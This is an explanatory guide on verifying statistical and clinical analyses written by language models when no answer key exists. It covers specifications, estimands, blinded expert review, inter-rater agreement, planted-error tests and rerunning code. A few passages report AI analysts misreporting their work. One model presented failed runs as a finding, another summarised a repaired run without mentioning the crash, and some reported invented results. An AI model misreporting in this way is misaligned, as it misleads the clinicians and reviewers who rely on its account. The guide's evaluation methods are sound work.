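# How to check statistical and clinical analyses written by language models when there is no answer key

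## What is being judged, and why there is no answer key

Statistical analysis turns the records of a clinical study into an estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and a conclusion that a doctor or regulator can act on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do parts of this work and sometimes all of it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes how a model working as an agent can write the analysis code, fit the statistical model, interpret the output and draft the report. Published research already uses such help. Claude Sonnet 5 helped write the scripts for a biomedical meta-analysis, *Reproducible Interferon-Centered Microglial Response at 7 Days After Traumatic Brain Injury*. Claude also helped build and run the statistical reanalysis that followed peer review of *Competence narrowing in AI-assisted oral English instruction*, a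 study of language teaching. Both papers state that a human verified the results, but neither had a list of correct answers to check the work against, because a new study does not come with one.

An artefact is a piece of analysis that a model has produced: a plan, code, a number, a prior distribution or a written result. A reference answer is an independently established correct result that someone could use to score the artefact. Exams and benchmarks have reference answers, but the analysis of a new trial does not, so whoever must decide whether to trust it has to find other grounds.

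### One trial and its artefacts

Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, gave ChatGPT a planning task that serves as a running example. A trial will compare a new drug with standard therapy in advanced pancreatic cancer, in two groups ("arms") of equal size. The investigators expect half the patients on standard therapy to survive at least 12 months, and half of those on the new drug at least 18 months. They will follow patients for two years and expect 15% to drop out.

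The first artefact is a plan covering how many patients to recruit, whom to include, what to measure and which statistical model to fit. Once the investigators accept the plan, it becomes the specification, the written statement of what the analysis must do.

Survival studies measure the hazard, which is the rate at which deaths occur among patients who are still alive. If the hazard stays constant over time, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median survival, which gives 0.0578 deaths per patient per month on standard therapy and 0.0385 on the new drug. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the hazard ratio (HR), here 0.667. At any moment, patients on the new drug would be dying at two-thirds the rate of those on standard therapy. An HR of 1 means no difference, and an HR above 1 means the new drug does harm.

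The second artefact is the code that estimates the HR from the real data. It must handle censoring, which occurs when patients drop out or are still alive when the trial ends, so the analyst knows only that they survived at least until they were last observed. The usual tool is the Cox model, a regression that assumes the ratio of the hazards between the arms stays constant over time (proportional hazards) but makes no assumption about how the hazard itself rises or falls.

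Suppose the trial has run, 191 patients have died, and the code returns an HR of 0.70 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.93. These results are invented, but the arithmetic is consistent. That number is the third artefact. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true HR, provided the model's assumptions hold. The interval's width depends mainly on the number of deaths, and four times as many deaths would roughly halve it.

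The last artefact in a conventional analysis is the written conclusion, such as "the new drug lowered the rate of death by 30%". A Bayesian analysis has one more artefact.

### Priors and posteriors

A Bayesian analysis treats the HR as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before anyone uses the study data, and a language model may well be the one to propose it. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data would be for each possible value of the HR. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the data are in:

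posterior probability of a value = (prior probability × likelihood of that value) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all possible values)

A simplified version of the trial, in which the HR can only be 1 (the drug does nothing) or 2/3 (the planned benefit), shows how the rule works. Early on, while the arms have equal numbers of living patients, the next death falls in the new-drug arm with probability 0.5 if the HR is 1, and 0.4 if it is 2/3. Three of the first ten deaths occur in that arm. The likelihood of this split is 0.117 if the drug does nothing and 0.215 if it has the planned benefit. Someone who began with even odds now gives the benefit a probability of 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 0.117), or 65%. A sceptic who began at 20% and saw the same ten deaths gets (0.2 × 0.215) ÷ (0.2 × 0.215 + 0.8 × 0.117), or 31%.

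In the real analysis the HR can take any positive value, so the prior is a curve. Say the language model proposes a prior centred on 1, with 95% of its probability between 0.50 and 2.0. Combining this prior with the trial's 191 deaths gives a posterior centred on about 0.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.57 to 0.96. The prior pulls the estimate slightly towards no difference. The credible interval means that, given this prior and this statistical model, the HR lies in that range with 95% probability. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

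For most realistic models, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so analysts use a sampler, an algorithm that draws values from it. If the sampler works, values turn up in proportion to their posterior probability, and the analyst can estimate a probability by counting draws. In the running example, about 3,955 of 4,000 draws would fall below 1, which puts the probability that the drug helps at roughly 99%. If the sampler has not worked, the same counting still produces a precise-looking figure, but it may be wrong.

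### The oracle problem

Software testers had to work without an answer key long before language models existed. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines "ground truth" as an oracle that always gives the right answer, which is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. Testers therefore use partial oracles. They can treat a crash as a fault whatever the program is for, and they can settle some other cases by checking known relationships between outputs. A human judges the rest. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in code written by language models, where in real use there is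 often no correct program to compare against.

Crashes are the easy part. The dangerous fault is the silent error, a mistake that leaves the code running and the output looking plausible. Dobler and colleagues caught one in the sample size for the pancreatic cancer trial. The standard formula, due to Schoenfeld, gives the number of deaths the trial needs:

deaths = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × (ln 0.667)²) ≈ 191

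The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, and each 0.5 is the share of patients in one arm. In nine of ten sessions GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, left out the two shares, which cuts the required number of deaths to about 48. After allowing for follow-up and dropout, GPT-4o gave totals of between 78 and 88 patients in those nine sessions, where standard software gives 334. Nothing in the output looked wrong, and 84 patients is an ordinary size for a trial, but this trial would have been far too small to detect the benefit it was meant to test for.

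A trusted formula exists for the sample size, but there is nothing comparable for the HR. The data are new, and nobody can look up the drug's true effect. The 0.667 in the plan is not an answer key, because it is the value the investigators hope for and the trial is meant to test.

A checker also cannot assume that a single right analysis exists. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, gave 16 groups of experts the same European survey data and asked whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke. The estimates for people who had never married, compared with those living with a spouse, ran from 0.72 to 1.31, so some groups found a lower risk and others a higher one. One team then changed only the study design, keeping the definitions, the adjustment for age, sex and education, and the regression method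 the same. The relative risk was 0.76 when the team looked at who had the disease at one time, and 1.10 when it followed healthy people forward. A possible reason is that never-married men more often die of a heart attack, and a survey at one time misses people who have already died.

Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, trace much of that spread to the question, which did not specify the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis should estimate. "Incidence" means new cases, which cannot be counted with data from a single point in time, so some of the 16 answers addressed a different question. But estimates from the ten groups that followed people over time still ranged from 0.95 to 1.31. AI analysts can also disagree when the estimand is fixed in advance. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed it in *Many AI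 Analysts, One Dataset*, and on one dataset the runs that passed an audit still produced effects in opposite directions. Dobler and colleagues had their own benchmark analysis for one task, a meta-analysis, but stressed that the task had no single correct model.

The last option is to have the model redo a published analysis and use the published result as the key, but published analyses contain unnoticed errors too. In 2018 the journal JAMA published a trial of a self-management programme for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, and reported fewer hospital admissions and emergency visits among patients in the programme. After the error was corrected, those patients had more of these events, averaging 1.4 in six months against 0.7 under usual care, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. According to the retraction notice, quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding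 a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), someone had recoded the two arms from "1, 2" to "0, 1" the wrong way round. The analyst had run test programs, but their output did not label the arms. Anyone who used the paper as a key before the retraction would have marked a correct analysis wrong. Published analyses can also have subtler flaws. The reference Cox models in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) turned out to violate proportional hazards and to ignore the clustering of data within patients.

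### Four questions in place of one

Without a reference answer, "is it right?" is too big a question to put to an artefact. It breaks down into four smaller ones that a checker can work on:

1. Does the code do what the specification says?
2. Does the specification suit the data and the clinical question?
3. Was the computation sound?
4. Does the text say what the results say?

An artefact can pass any one of these and fail another. The lung disease trial had a sensible plan, and its paper accurately reported the code's output, but the code had swapped the arms. The same mistake in the pancreatic cancer trial would turn an HR of 0.70 into 1.43, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.90. The result would look just as solid, but it would make an effective drug appear harmful.

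Code can also follow its specification perfectly when the specification is wrong. In many cancer trials, patients on standard therapy may switch to the new drug once their disease progresses. Comparing the arms as randomised will then typically understate the drug's effect compared with never receiving it. If the clinicians asked about that effect, the plan is wrong even if the code carries it out perfectly. Dobler and colleagues saw the reverse with GPT-4o. They described a lung cancer trial with switching and asked for the effect if nobody had switched. All ten sessions defined the estimand correctly, but none produced fully correct code to estimate it, so a reviewer who read only the plans would have passed all ten.

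Computation can fail even when both the plan and the formulas are right. Dobler and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to estimate the accuracy of two diagnostic tests when nobody knows which patients truly have the disease. It gave a correct likelihood every time, but its code let the search for the best-fitting probabilities reach 0 and 1, where the calculation breaks down, and returned unusable solutions. Limiting the search to between 0.001 and 0.999 fixed the problem. Human analysts have had similar problems. *Diurnal Temperature Range is a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease Death* reports that a widely used function in the statistics package S-PLUS had default settings that could stop the calculation before the estimates had settled, which biased both the estimates and their margins of error. Checking the script against the plan would not have revealed this error.

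The text also has to be judged on whether it matches the results. Suppose the trial had found exactly the planned HR of 0.667, and the model wrote that the drug "prevents a third of deaths". Under the plan's assumptions, 75% of patients on standard therapy would have died by two years, against 60% on the new drug, which is a fifth fewer deaths. The rate of dying would have fallen by a third, but that is a different claim, and a patient would care about the difference. Other mismatches are cruder. Dobler and colleagues found that the intermediate figures in ChatGPT's explanations did not always match what its code had computed. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts confidently reported results that were entirely invented.

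The possible checks depend on the artefact. For example, a plan has nothing to execute, and a sampler's output needs tests that don't apply to prose.

| Artefact | In the running example | Questions that apply | Checks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Cox model, all randomised patients, 334 recruited | Does the specification suit the data and the clinical question? | Expert review; review by another model; repeat runs (fresh attempts by a model at the same task); recalculation of the sample size |
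| Code | Script that estimates the HR | Does the code do what the specification says? | Running it from a clean start; line-by-line review; known-answer tests (artificial or altered data with a known right result); repeat runs |
| Number | HR 0.70, interval 0.53 to 0.93 | Code, specification and computation all bear on it | Tracing it to the code and data behind it; recalculation in other software; repeat runs |
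| Prior | Centred on 1, 95% between 0.50 and 2.0 | Does the specification suit the data and the clinical question? | Expert review against clinical knowledge; rerunning the analysis with other priors |
| Posterior from a sampler | HR 0.74, interval 0.57 to 0.96 | Was the computation sound? Does the model suit the data? | Sampler diagnostics; simulation-based calibration (can the sampler recover values drawn from the prior?); posterior predictive checks (real data against data simulated from the fitted model) |
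| Written conclusion | "Lowered the rate of death by 30%" | Does the text say what the results say? | Matching each figure and claim to the output; expert review; review by another model |

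## Setting up and running an expert review

People who know the field can review a plan, a script, a prior or a paragraph of results, and only they can decide whether a specification suits the clinical question. Much depends on how someone asks them. A colleague who receives a long analysis with the request to "check this" has to guess what would count as a mistake, and will probably read most closely the parts nearest to their own work. A more dependable review has six steps:

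1. Write the specification and the acceptance rules before anyone sees the model's output.
2. Split the artefact into claims that a reviewer can accept or reject.
3. Choose reviewers for each type of claim.
4. Hide which model, or which person, produced the work.
5. Have the reviewers score it independently.
6. Reconcile the scores, and keep the originals.

### Writing the specification first

Reviewers have to write their specification before they read the model's analysis, because a fluent analysis changes its reader's idea of what it should have been. Suppose a model's script stops following patients on the day they switch drugs, and a comment in the code gives a sensible-sounding reason. A reviewer may well find that reason persuasive without a specification to check the script against. If the specification requires follow-up until death, the reviewer will see that the script departs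 from it.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) sets out the standard framework for this step in clinical trials. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The framework defines the estimand by naming the treatments, the population, the variable measured for each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. In the pancreatic cancer trial, these are the new drug against standard therapy, all randomised patients, the time from randomisation to death, and the HR.

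The estimand must also cover intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. One example is a patient switching to the new drug when the disease progresses. The guidance describes five strategies for handling these events, and each answers a different clinical question.

| Strategy | The question it answers in the pancreatic cancer trial |
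|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How does survival compare between the arms, whatever patients took after progression? |
| Hypothetical | How would survival have compared if patients on standard therapy had been unable to switch? |
| Composite | How long do patients go before they either die or switch? |
| While on treatment | How do the death rates compare up to the moment of switching? |
| Principal stratum | What does the drug do for patients who would not switch if they received standard therapy? |

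The choice of strategy can change the answer substantially. Suppose that patients in the standard arm spend half their follow-up time on the new drug after switching, and that their death rate drops immediately from the planned 0.0578 per month to the new drug's 0.0385. (Real patients whose cancer has progressed would do worse.) The standard arm then averages 0.0481 deaths per patient per month, and the treatment-policy HR is 0.0385 ÷ 0.0481, or 0.80. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths to detect an HR of 0.80, compared with 191 for 0.667. An unstated but wrong choice of strategy could therefore make both the effect and the trial size in a model's analysis wrong, even if the code has no errors.

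The FDA guidance also gives a useful test of whether a specification is finished: a third party should be able to replicate the analysis precisely from it. One way to apply this test is to give the specification to a programmer who has not seen the model's work and ask for a list of everything they would have to guess, such as how many days make a month or whether a patient who withdrew before the first dose counts. The model has already made some choice on every item in that list. Six years after ICH finalised the framework, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, listed topics in it that still need clarification.

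### Deciding what will count as a pass

Acceptance rules, set before scoring begins, specify which failures mean reviewers reject the artefact, which ones send it back for correction, how closely numbers must match, and who decides when reviewers disagree. Without these rules, a team that has already committed to presenting at a conference will be tempted to decide after scoring that 80% is good enough.

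Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models by hand on work its own staff do, such as planning research and drafting short articles. This work has no answer key, so the graders used the standard they would apply to an employee. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The items a model passes may be the easier ones.

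One failure from that round would be just as damaging in a clinical analysis. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even if most of the experiment was sound. A trial analyst who made the same mistake might report a failed blood test as a low result.

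*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round with newer models, published in November. None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So a model's benchmark results are a poor guide to how much checking its work will need. These were Epoch's own tasks and none was a clinical trial, so the percentages do not carry over to tr

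ial analyses. An average is still the wrong basis for an acceptance rule whenever one failure can overturn the result.

### From one request to eight claims

Suppose a model has analysed the finished pancreatic cancer trial. The specification calls for the treatment-policy strategy, and the review request is "Please check that the survival analysis is right." That request might become the eight claims below, each with a reviewer and a condition for accepting it.

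| Claim | Reviewer | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analysis includes every randomised patient | Programmer | It has 334 patients, 167 in each arm, and their identifiers match the randomisation list |
| 2. The arms have the right labels, and the HR divides new drug by standard therapy | Programmer | Every patient's arm matches the randomisation list, and standard therapy is the comparison group |
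| 3. Survival time runs from randomisation to death from any cause, in months | Clinician and programmer | Hand calculation from the records of ten patients gives the same times |
| 4. Follow-up of patients not known to have died ends at their last contact | Statistician | The script counts 191 deaths, as the trial's death records do, and treats nobody else as dead |
| 5. Patients who switched drugs stay in their original arm and in follow-up | Statistician | No line of the script removes them or stops their follow-up at the switch |
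| 6. The ratio of the hazards is roughly constant over time | Statistician | A plot and a formal test show no clear trend |
| 7. The HR of 0.70 and its interval, 0.53 to 0.93, come from this script | Programmer | The figures in the text match the output to two decimals |
| 8. "Lowered the rate of death by 30%" describes the HR and claims nothing more | Clinician and statistician | The text never turns the rate into a share of deaths prevented |

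The acceptance rule here could be to reject the analysis if any of claims 1 to 5, or claim 7, fails. If claim 6 fails, the analysis should go back to the statistician who wrote the specification, because an HR that changes over time may be calculated correctly, but a single number no longer describes the drug's effect well. If only claim 8 fails, someone rewrites the sentence. Claim 2 is the most worthwhile to check for the time it takes, and checking it would have exposed the swapped arms in the lung disease trial report that JAMA retracted.

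None of the eight claims tests the specification itself. That needs a separate review, preferably by a clinician who did not help to write it. Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *From RAGs to riches*, offer an early scheme for judging trial documents of this kind. They argue that human writers of trial protocols vary too much to supply a single "ground truth", so they broke quality into four dimensions:

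- clinical thinking and logic, which measures how closely the text follows regulators' recommendations;
- transparency and references, which covers whether the cited sources exist and are relevant;
- medical and clinical terminology;
- content relevance and suitability, including whether the text fits the disease and the phase of the trial.

Each dimension consists of requirements that a protocol section either meets or fails. Markey and colleagues applied them to 140 sections written by GPT-4 for 14 diseases, and to another 140 from a version of GPT-4 that could look up regulatory guidance, past trials and scientific papers. Human experts did part of the scoring, and GPT-4 did the rest. The basic version scored over 99% on terminology but just over 40% on clinical thinking. For a tuberculosis trial, it proposed excluding patients with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. The regulators'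 guidance recommends including these groups, particularly patients with HIV, because so many people have both infections. The version with access to the guidance scored roughly twice as high on clinical thinking.

This scheme uses the regulator's guidance in place of an answer key. That works well for the tuberculosis example, where the guidance addresses the exact point. It cannot help where regulators have published nothing, and a protocol could follow all the general advice and still be wrong for a particular drug. Markey and colleagues say they did not tailor the scheme to particular treatments.

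They also scored each section of a protocol separately, so they could not see whether the sections were consistent with each other. Checking a list of claims one by one has the same weakness. The plan for the pancreatic cancer trial might assume two years of follow-up while the script stops counting deaths at 12 months, and two reviewers with one document each could both find nothing wrong. At least one person should read everything from the plan to the conclusion, looking only for contradictions.

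### Choosing reviewers and hiding the author

Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a large review of this type in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*. They collected 207 statistical analysis tasks that a statistics student could handle, ranging from simple summaries to survival models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote a program for every task in SAS, a statistical language common in the pharmaceutical industry, which produced 621 programs to judge.

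Nine raters with experience of SAS and statistics scored them on ten criteria, each worth up to five points. All nine first trained together on the criteria and the scale, then worked in three groups of three, and each group received only the material it needed:

| Group | What the raters received | What they judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, the data description, the model's code, and human-verified code for the same task | Correctness and readability of the code (five criteria) | 94% |
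| 2 | The log that SAS writes when it runs a program | Whether the code ran without errors or warnings (two criteria) | 61% |
| 3 | The log and the printed output | Whether the output was correct, relevant and concise (three criteria) | 52% |

For every task, the researchers shuffled the three models' answers so that raters would not know which model had written each one. Three raters scored each criterion independently, for a total of 18,630 scores. A central system flagged anomalies, and a quality controller for each group reviewed the scores before the models' identities were revealed. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the public dataset of tasks, programs and scores, which other researchers can use to test new ways of judging statistical code.

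All three models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the groups of scores is more interesting, because people who read the code thought it nearly perfect, yet much of it did not run. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since readability counted towards the first score and code that produced no output earned zero on the third. But the gap also appears in the criteria about correctness. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 on each of the three correctness criteria that raters judged by reading the code, but 2.45 on the correctness of its output. Many of the faults were tiny, such as a wrong variable name, or "residuals" where SAS requires "residual".

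Judging the code by reading it even ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-3.5 scored best for code quality. Llama scored worst, mostly because it tended to offer several solutions to one problem and lost points for conciseness, but its output was the most correct, and significantly better than that of GPT-3.5. A review that combines style and correctness in a single score can therefore favour the less correct program. Under this scheme, a tidy program that never ran could still score 25 of the 50 points. That is fine for comparing models, but it would be dangerous to use such a score to decide whether to accept a program for a trial.

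The raters in the first group also had the advantage of human-verified code, which nobody has for a new study. One task asked for an analysis of how much copper plates warp at different temperatures, with temperature treated as a set of categories. The verified program has four lines, and the second line declares temperature as a category. A rater who compares the two programs will notice if the model's version lacks that declaration. Without it, some SAS procedures raise no error but treat temperature as a number and fit a straight line, which is a different analysis.

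A reviewer without verified code has to know that the declaration matters and then notice that it is missing. This takes more time and expertise, and the model's choices seem natural when its program is the only one the reviewer sees. The specification has to replace the verified code as the reference, so it should state such details outright ("treat temperature as four categories"). It also helps if the reviewer writes down the main steps they expect to find before opening the script. Since raters who had the verified code still gave 94% to programs that often failed, a favourable review done without it deserves even less weight.

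Hiding who wrote each analysis matters because reviewers' opinions of a model or a colleague could influence their ratings. Shuffling the analyses doesn't hide their style, and an attentive rater could have learned to recognise Llama by its multiple solutions. When a single model did all the work, there is nothing to shuffle, but the organiser can still remove the model's name and any remarks about its own confidence, and add a script by a human analyst to the set.

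If a human has done the same analysis, reviewers can also compare the two versions directly. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, did this without knowing which version was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. This only ranks the two versions, so the better of two clinical trial analyses may still have swapped the trial arms.

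### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Reviewers should score alone because people find it hard to ignore an opinion they have already heard. Independent scores also make it possible to measure how much the reviewers agree, although the obvious measure can mislead. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each judge the same 100 outputs.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 6 | 91 |
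| A rejects | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 analyses, but they would agree almost as often by chance, because both accept nearly everything. If each accepted 91% at random, both would accept 82.8% of the analyses (0.91 × 0.91) and both would reject 0.8% (0.09 × 0.09), for a total agreement of 83.6%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

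kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. For these two reviewers, it is about a quarter of the way from 0 to 1. The table shows that B rejected only three of the nine outputs A rejected. If they had both accepted 44 outputs, both rejected another 44 and disagreed on the same 12, agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Because kappa depends so heavily on how common rejections are, anyone who reports it should also show the full table.

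Even a high kappa would not show that the reviewers were right. The table above, with its kappa of 0.27, could arise whether each reviewer caught every serious error or missed most of them. If only the three outputs that both reviewers rejected contain a serious error, each reviewer caught all three and raised six false alarms. If all 15 outputs that at least one reviewer rejected contain a serious error, and so do ten that both accepted, each reviewer caught only nine of the 25.

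Reviewers who share habits agree more often but also miss the same errors. For example, two reviewers who check only whether a sample size looks normal for a cancer trial would both accept GPT-4o's figure of 84 patients, when the correct figure was 334. Careful studies train reviewers together, which makes their scores more consistent, but if the training contains a mistake, they will all make it.

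Song and colleagues measured consistency differently, by fitting a statistical model that gives each rater a personal baseline, to see whether some were more lenient than others. The variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with 2.80 for the variance the model left unexplained, and they concluded that the raters were highly consistent. This shows that no rater was much harsher than the rest, but two raters can give the same average score and still disagree about every program. The quality controllers had also resolved inconsistencies before this analysis, so the final scores may agree better than the first ones did.

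Reviewers A and B should begin reconciliation with the 12 outputs on which they disagreed. Two people cannot break a tie by voting, and a compromise score is meaningless for a claim such as "the arms have the right labels". They should return to the evidence by opening the randomisation list, running the disputed line of code or rereading the specification. Sometimes the specification will allow both readings, and then its authors have to correct it and someone has to review the affected claims again. A third person should also recheck a random sample of the 85 outputs that both reviewers accepted, because any errors they both missed would be among them. The original scores and lists of faults should stay on file, partly because the overlap between the two lists helps to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed.

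### How many errors reviewers find

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, and each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to an in-person training session, a self-taught course or no training.

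On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the second and third papers, they found averages of 2.71 and 3.0. In all three papers, the error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Training made only a small difference. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

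These counts may understate how many errors reviewers can find. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ and one of the paper's co-authors, has described a similar test in which 300 reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors and nobody found more than five. One of the 300 replied in Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look further if the editors wished. Three fatal flaws are enough for a journal to decide whether to publish, but someone who intends to correct an analysis and use it needs the whole list and should ask for it.

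Several reviewers can still miss many errors. If each has a 29% chance of finding any given error and they work independently, three reviewers will all miss about 36% of the errors (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). The true share is probably higher, because some errors are harder to find and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. This is the main argument for giving reviewers a list of claims to check. A reviewer told to check 334 identifiers against the randomisation list does not have to rely on noticing that something looks odd.

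The BMJ experiments used research papers with human-devised errors, so they do not measure how well reviewers find a language model's own mistakes in a clinical analysis. A team can get some idea by planting errors in the script its reviewers check. The organiser might copy the model's script, swap the arm labels, count a few censored patients as deaths, and end follow-up when patients switch drugs. A reviewer who misses two of the three has probably missed other things. The organiser must keep a written record of every planted error and run the final analysis from the untouched original.

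Expert review takes time, but few studies measure precisely how much. Song and colleagues report that more than ten statistics faculty members and doctoral candidates spent hundreds of hours on their evaluation. Even 200 hours would come to about 19 minutes for each of the 621 programs, and these were short, since the human-verified solutions typically ran to fewer than ten lines. Markey and colleagues, who work for the Boston Consulting Group, report that in their experience with recent trials, a model cut the time needed to write a first draft from days or weeks to minutes. The whole process, including review, typically became only 25% to 50% shorter because human experts still had to check every document.

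## Running the code and tracing each number back to it

Code can read well and still fail when run, as it often did in Song and colleagues' study. Someone has to run the model's code, watch what happens to the data along the way, and find where each number in the text came from. This takes six steps:

1. Rerun the delivered script from start to finish in a clean environment, meaning a computer or container with nothing left over from earlier work.
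2. Keep the complete log of that run.
3. Count the rows, patients and events after every filter and merge.
4. Read the model formula against the specification.
5. Run the checks on the statistical model's assumptions.
6. Match every reported number, with its unit and direction, to the log.

A programmer can do the first three steps and most of the last. A statistician needs to check the formula and the assumptions, and a clinician should judge whether the direction of each effect makes sense.

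### What a successful run establishes

If the script for the pancreatic cancer trial prints a hazard ratio of 0.70, the checker knows that this code produces that figure from this data file and that the model did not invent it. The checker still has to confirm that the file contains the right patients and that the code uses the formula in the specification, since the code that swapped the arms in the lung disease trial also ran without errors.

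Whether the model ran any code still matters a great deal. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, gave language models 35 questions with validated answers, based on a large US household survey. Models made large errors when they had to answer by reasoning alone. When they could write and run Python on the data, they answered between 75% and 92% of the descriptive questions correctly, depending on the model, according to an accompanying article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026). ChatGPT 5.1 answered every question about cause and effect correctly, but not every question about population totals and averages. A number that a model produced without running code is therefore not worth tracing. But even with code, the best-scoring model got 8% of the descriptive questions wrong.

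Wrong answers often come with no warning. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an AI data analyst called DS-STAR scored zero on benchmark tasks. In 405 of them (70%), it had delivered a normal-looking result. *DARE* (2026) describes a tool that helps AI agents find suitable functions in R, a statistical programming language. Agents using it still got 378 of 1,000 runs wrong. In 209 of those they reported an incorrect value, and in another 113 an incorrect count, shape or selection of data. Only 26 runs hit the step limit before finishing.

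### Twenty-seven runs on one set of eye data

Wu, Fu and colleagues looked closely at such errors in a clinical analysis in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They used public data on 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. An earlier study had published both the data and its R script, so the researchers had a reference answer to score against. The analysis covered three outcomes, with vision measured in letters read on a standard chart:

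- the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters;
- how long it stayed at that level;
- the time until it declined to 35 letters or fewer.

Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models, in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes files and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The researchers ran three tasks three times in each mode, in independent sessions, for a total of 27 runs. In the first task, Claude only had to suggest research questions. In the second, it received the clinical aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the third, it carried out a finished plan that it was given.

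Seventeen of the 18 analysis runs finished, and their estimates of the median time to each outcome were almost identical. For the first outcome, the estimates were all 2.03 or 2.04 years. Anyone who compared only the medians would have accepted all 17 analyses, although most of them differed from the reference elsewhere.

### Rerunning the script and keeping the log

A script may run on the machine where the model wrote it only because a package or data table was left over from an earlier attempt. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, measured how often this kind of dependence causes problems. They asked three coding agents to write programs for 50 tasks in each of four languages, and ran every program in a fresh container. In Python, 88% of the programs by OpenAI's Codex ran on the first attempt, as did 86% of those by Claude Code and 32% of those by Google's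 Gemini Code Assist. Every Python program ran after the agents were shown the error messages and allowed up to ten revisions. The tasks were general ones, such as converting files, and none was in R. A crash in a clean environment is therefore common and usually fixable, and it is only weak evidence that the statistics are wrong.

Code that analyzes medical data can crash in additional ways. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, asked eight models for code to predict the length of pregnancy and the risk of preterm birth from molecular data. The code failed because it loaded packages that do not exist, selected variables that were not in the data, failed to merge measurements with patient records, or called functions incorrectly. Only four models completed any tasks. Their R code finished 14 of 16 tasks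 and their Python code finished 7 of 16. These rates are out of date because the models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, but the list of faults can still help a programmer read an error log.

A repair needs more attention than the crash that prompted it, because a model can fix a failed merge by discarding the patients who did not match, and the next run will look fine. In one of the Chat runs, the plan was to treat starting vision as a continuous number, in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. Claude corrected the problem and summarised the results of the second attempt without mentioning the first. Even without a reference answer, a clean rerun of the delivered script would have exposed this, because the script would have crashed again and could not have produced the summary.

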